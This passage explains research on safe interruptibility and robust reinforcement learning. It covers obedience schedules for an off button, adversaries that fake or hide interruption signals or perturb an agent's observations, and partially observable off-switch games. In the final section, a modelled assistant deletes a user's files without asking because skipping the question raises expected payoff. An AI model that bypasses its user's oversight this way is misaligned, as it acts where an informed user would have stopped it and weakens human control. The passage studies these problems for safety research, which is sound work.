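T₁(i) is the probability of rank i on the first visit, and T∞(i) is the final value of that probability. For a barred rank, T∞(i) is 0 and T(i) decreases as 1/√n. The probability of disobedience must then not decrease as 1/n, because its product with T(i) would decrease as 1/n^1.5, and the sum of these products would be finite.

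The faster schedule works if every action keeps a positive probability p in the limit, because the products are then about pc′/n and their sum is infinite. This result is Theorem 7.2, which applies to the hybrid for any finite ω and to rank-based agents that bar no actions.

With c′ = 0.5, after 10,000 visits to a state, an agent obeys the button 99.5% of the time on the slower schedule and 99.995% on the faster one. If the operator had pressed the button on every one of those visits, the agent would have ignored it about 99 times on the slower schedule and about 5 times on the faster one.

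Ruling out the cliff completely therefore makes the agent slower to obey. If each state has its own settings, the slower schedule is necessary only in critical states, but an operator is most likely to intervene in those states.

The interruption signal is also part of what the agent observes. An adversary who can hide the signal can keep the agent from obeying it, and one who can fake it can make a fully obedient agent stop whenever the adversary chooses. Orseau and Armstrong mention that the button could be a digitally signed message. A signature would prevent an adversary from faking the signal but not from hiding it, and the 2018 theorems don't cover either attack.

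### Virtuous safety

Åslund and colleagues combine these properties in one definition. A learning agent is virtuously safe if it meets five conditions:

1. Its permanent randomness is ψ∞.
2. Its exploration is resilient.
3. In the limit, it takes unsafe actions with at most negligible probability.
4. It is dynamically safely interruptible, the property from the group's 2017 paper.
5. Its Q-values converge to the solution of the update equation for its final exploration rule.

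The thesis keeps this structure but uses the corrected notion of resilience. It also splits the third condition into "completely" safe exploration, where the probability reaches 0, and "practically" safe exploration, where large enough penalties bring it as close to 0 as the designer likes.

The definition is weaker than it sounds because it sets no minimum for ψ∞. In the thesis, the second condition also applies to the exploration rule in general, not to the agent's actual settings, so a rule is contingency-resilient if someone could tune it to be more even. A hybrid agent with a very large ω would still qualify, even though it gives nearly all its random actions to one fallback.

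Theorem 8.1 gives the first of two designs for a virtuously safe agent. The agent uses rank-based exploration and the slower schedule, and learns by Q-learning or Safe-Sarsa, the repaired version of Sarsa. The probabilities of the lowest n ranks go to 0, where n is the largest number of unsafe actions in any critical state, and the other non-greedy ranks have roughly equal probabilities. The designer has to know n in advance and make sure that unsafe actions have the lowest Q-values. Under these conditions, the probability of an unsafe action goes to 0.

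The second design, in Theorem 8.2, uses the hybrid with the faster schedule and the same learning rules. The designer no longer has to count unsafe actions, but every critical state must offer at least two actions that are not unsafe, and the penalties must be severe enough. The value of ω must be above 0 and should be small for resilience. The theorem does not specify how small ω or how severe the penalties should be, and the cliff table shows that the two choices depend on each other.

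Neither design protects the agent while it learns. Convergence requires the agent to try every action infinitely often, including the fatal ones. If the probability of a barred action starts at 0.02 and decreases as 1/√n, where n counts visits to a given edge square, an uninterrupted agent steps off the cliff from that square about 4 times in its first 10,000 visits and about 40 times in a million. The total grows without bound, even though the probability goes to 0. The theorems also assume that every state is reachable from every other, so they don't cover a fall that destroys the agent, and someone has to bring it back after each fall.

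Hans and colleagues had already approached this problem differently. Before trying an action, their agent estimates the worst reward that could follow. If it reaches an unknown state, a backup policy leads it back to familiar states. In both turbine experiments, the agent explored much of the state space without a fatal transition.

More recent work proves guarantees of this kind. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter keeps the agent safe throughout training and, if it is valid and permissive enough, does not reduce long-run performance. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent enters only states already certified as safe, and exploration ends after a bounded number of steps. The 2018 designs work without such certification but require exploration to continue forever.

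The designs also require a table of Q-values, although the paper's case for an adversary rests largely on the weaknesses of neural networks. In the thesis, Åslund added neural networks and game theory to the list of future work, along with the idea of an AI that stops by itself at regular intervals until someone presses an "on-switch". Neither version contains an experiment.

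## Reception and later work on the same problems

In 2018, Åslund and colleagues wrote that there was hardly any theory of reinforcement learning under attack, and that their paper would start it. Other researchers later developed such a theory, but the papers discussed below do not cite Åslund and colleagues.

The preprint is marked "Work in progress". As of August 2025, Åslund and colleagues had posted no revision, and no peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared. Only the thesis contains the corrections, so the preprint still has the reversed definition of resilience. EPFL catalogues the thesis as Aslund (2018), *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning (Master Thesis version)*, and dates it 30 July, a month after the date on its title page.

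One citation index lists five later works that cite the paper. They include the 2019 doctoral thesis of co-author El Mhamdi and papers by Yuan and colleagues (2019) and Haseena and colleagues (2020). Another is a survey by Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, which covers ways to check that autonomous systems behave as specified.

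In the fifth, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an advanced agent may take control of its own reward signal, because it cannot tell from its observations whether the reward stands for something else or is itself the goal. Åslund and colleagues had set aside errors in the reward function as a separate question.

Issue 10 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, and *The Alignment Newsletter #11* (2018), by rohinmshah, both came out within three weeks of the preprint and do not mention it.

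### An adversary that knows the policy

The 2018 model assigns fixed probabilities to false observations. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues explain why fixed probabilities cannot represent the worst case, in which the adversary picks the false observation that most harms a particular policy.

In their model, the adversary shows the agent a state ν(s) in place of the true state s. The agent chooses its action from π(a | ν(s)), while the reward and the next state still depend on s. Unlike the 2018 model, theirs limits the adversary to states in a set B(s), such as those within a sensor's margin of error.

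An appendix works through an example with three states and γ = 0.99, in which the adversary can make any state look like any other. (Two rewards in the appendix carry the wrong next state, which the table corrects.)

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | stay, 0 | go to S₂, +1 |
| S₂ | go to S₃, +1 | stay, 0 |
| S₃ | go to S₂, +1 | go to S₁, 0 |

An agent that sees the true state can earn 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100. If the adversary shows this agent S₂ when it is in S₁, and S₁ when it is in S₂ or S₃, the agent takes the wrong action every time and earns nothing. An agent that tosses a coin ignores what it observes, so it earns 50 with or without the adversary.

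In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Theorem 3 of the 2020 paper shows that this fails under attack. In the example, the best deterministic candidate takes action 1 everywhere. It earns 100 from S₂ or S₃ but nothing from S₁, so it doesn't match the coin toss from every starting point.

An optimal policy may not exist (Theorem 4). To be sure of 100 from S₂, the agent must take action 1 whatever it observes, but then it can never leave S₁.

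The example can also be used to test permanent randomness. An agent that learned in the healthy environment and takes the non-greedy action with probability ψ earns 100(1 − ψ) without an attack and 100ψ under the worst attack.

| Agent | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 | 0 |
| ψ = 0.02 | 98 | 2 |
| Coin toss (ψ = 0.5) | 50 | 50 |
| Starts with action 1, repeats it while it pays, otherwise switches | at least 98 | at least 98 |

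The later theory supports the 2018 paper's central idea, but a small amount of randomness achieves little here. The agent in the last row uses no randomness and does far better. It remembers only its last action and whether that action was rewarded, so false observations cannot affect it, although false rewards could.

Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, found that memory also helps in larger problems, where agents whose neural networks keep a record of the past can be more robust. Åslund and colleagues had named such agents as a subject for future work.

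### Acting alike in states that look alike

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also limit the damage an adversary can do to a given policy. Their Theorem 5 compares the expected total reward with and without the worst adversary. In no state can the difference be larger than

α × max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

where the maximum runs over all states s and all states ŝ that the adversary may show in place of s. D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the action probabilities. It is 0 if the agent behaves identically in both states and 1 if it never takes the same action in both. The constant is

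α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward)

In the three-state example, α is about 19,800, while the agent can lose at most 100. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.005. It is more useful as a guide to training, since it suggests that an agent should behave similarly in states the adversary can swap.

A little randomness barely helps with this. With two actions and ψ = 0.02, the distance between two states with different greedy actions is still 0.96.

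The method that follows from the theorem adds a penalty during training. For a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, the penalty applies when a permitted false observation could change the greedy action or come close to changing it. The trained agent can still be fully greedy. In the trap from the 2018 paper, this penalty would favour the deterministic remedy of taking b in both y and z.

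The experiments covered Atari games and simulated robots. In the games, the adversary could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. With the robots, it could slightly alter their sensor readings. The robots used PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly. The next table gives average rewards. It shows the lowest result among the attacks tried and the more robust of two versions of the penalty.

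| Task | Standard, no attack | Standard, attacked | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (DQN) | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway (DQN) | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Hopper (PPO) | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Under attack, the standard agent's score in Pong fell from the best possible to the worst. The researchers could certify that no attack within the pixel limit would have changed any action the penalized agents took in the Pong and Freeway test games. In RoadRunner, another Atari game, they could certify only 47.5% of the actions, though the attacks they tried did not lower the score.

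The robot results have no such guarantee and depend on the attacks chosen. A year later, Zhang and Chen trained the adversary by reinforcement learning and obtained much stronger attacks. This is possible because finding the best false observations to feed an agent with a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They then alternated between training the agent and training the adversary.

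Simply attacking the agent during training worked badly in the 2020 experiments. In Hopper, attacks on half of the training steps reduced the agent's reward when it was not under attack from 3,168 to 174, and attacks on every step reduced it to 6. Åslund and colleagues had cited an earlier method of this kind as having made agents more robust.

The penalty works well when the adversary can make only small changes and the same action suits all the states it can make the agent confuse. Permanent randomness is meant for larger, unforeseen confusions, which the 2020 experiments did not test.

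### An assistant that bypasses its user

Later work on interruption also dropped the assumption that the machine has perfect information, and dropped it for the human too. This work builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, which Åslund and colleagues mention as another approach that assumed no adversary.

In this game, a robot can act at once, wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the human, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, while waiting is worth 0.5, because the human stops the bad action. A robot designed to maximize value to the human will therefore wait.

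This argument requires the human to know at least as much as the robot. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues give the human and the robot each some information the other lacks. The human is still rational, and both sides still want the same outcome.

In their main example, an assistant has some code to delete a user's files. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the user knows the operating system version. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

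| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell which code it has. On version 1.0, saying yes is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, saying yes is worth 2, so the user agrees. The average over both versions is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average then rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. Under this policy, the assistant sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which an informed user would have stopped. Requiring it to ask every time would prevent this but lower the average by 0.75 per job.

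Unlike a Sarsa agent that has learned to avoid the button, the assistant bypasses the user because this gives the user a better result on average.

If the assistant could first tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision correctly and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can report everything it observes can always leave the decision to the human without loss. More limited communication can make an assistant defer less often. In one of their constructions, adding a single possible message turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does.

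Giving the human more information can also reduce oversight. A second example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking. The user then agrees only for version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the user sees the full version number, always asking gives an average of 7/6. But the assistant can average 4/3 by running code A without asking and asking only about code B, because the user then refuses only in the case worth −5. The better-informed user therefore decides on only one of the two types of code.

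Garber and colleagues prove that these games always have an optimal pair of deterministic policies, so randomness has no advantage. Each side decides at most once, and nobody chooses the observations to cause harm. Randomness can help when an adversary adapts to the policy, as in the 2020 example, or when an agent without memory repeatedly faces the same confusing observation, as in the 1994 example. The case for permanent randomness therefore requires an adversary or repetition, not just imperfect information.

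The model also assumes that asking has no downside and that the payoff captures what the human wants. Garber and colleagues doubt that the second assumption holds in practice, because a payoff function may leave out part of a person's preferences. An assistant that skips the question because doing so gives a higher payoff could then do something the user would have wanted to stop.
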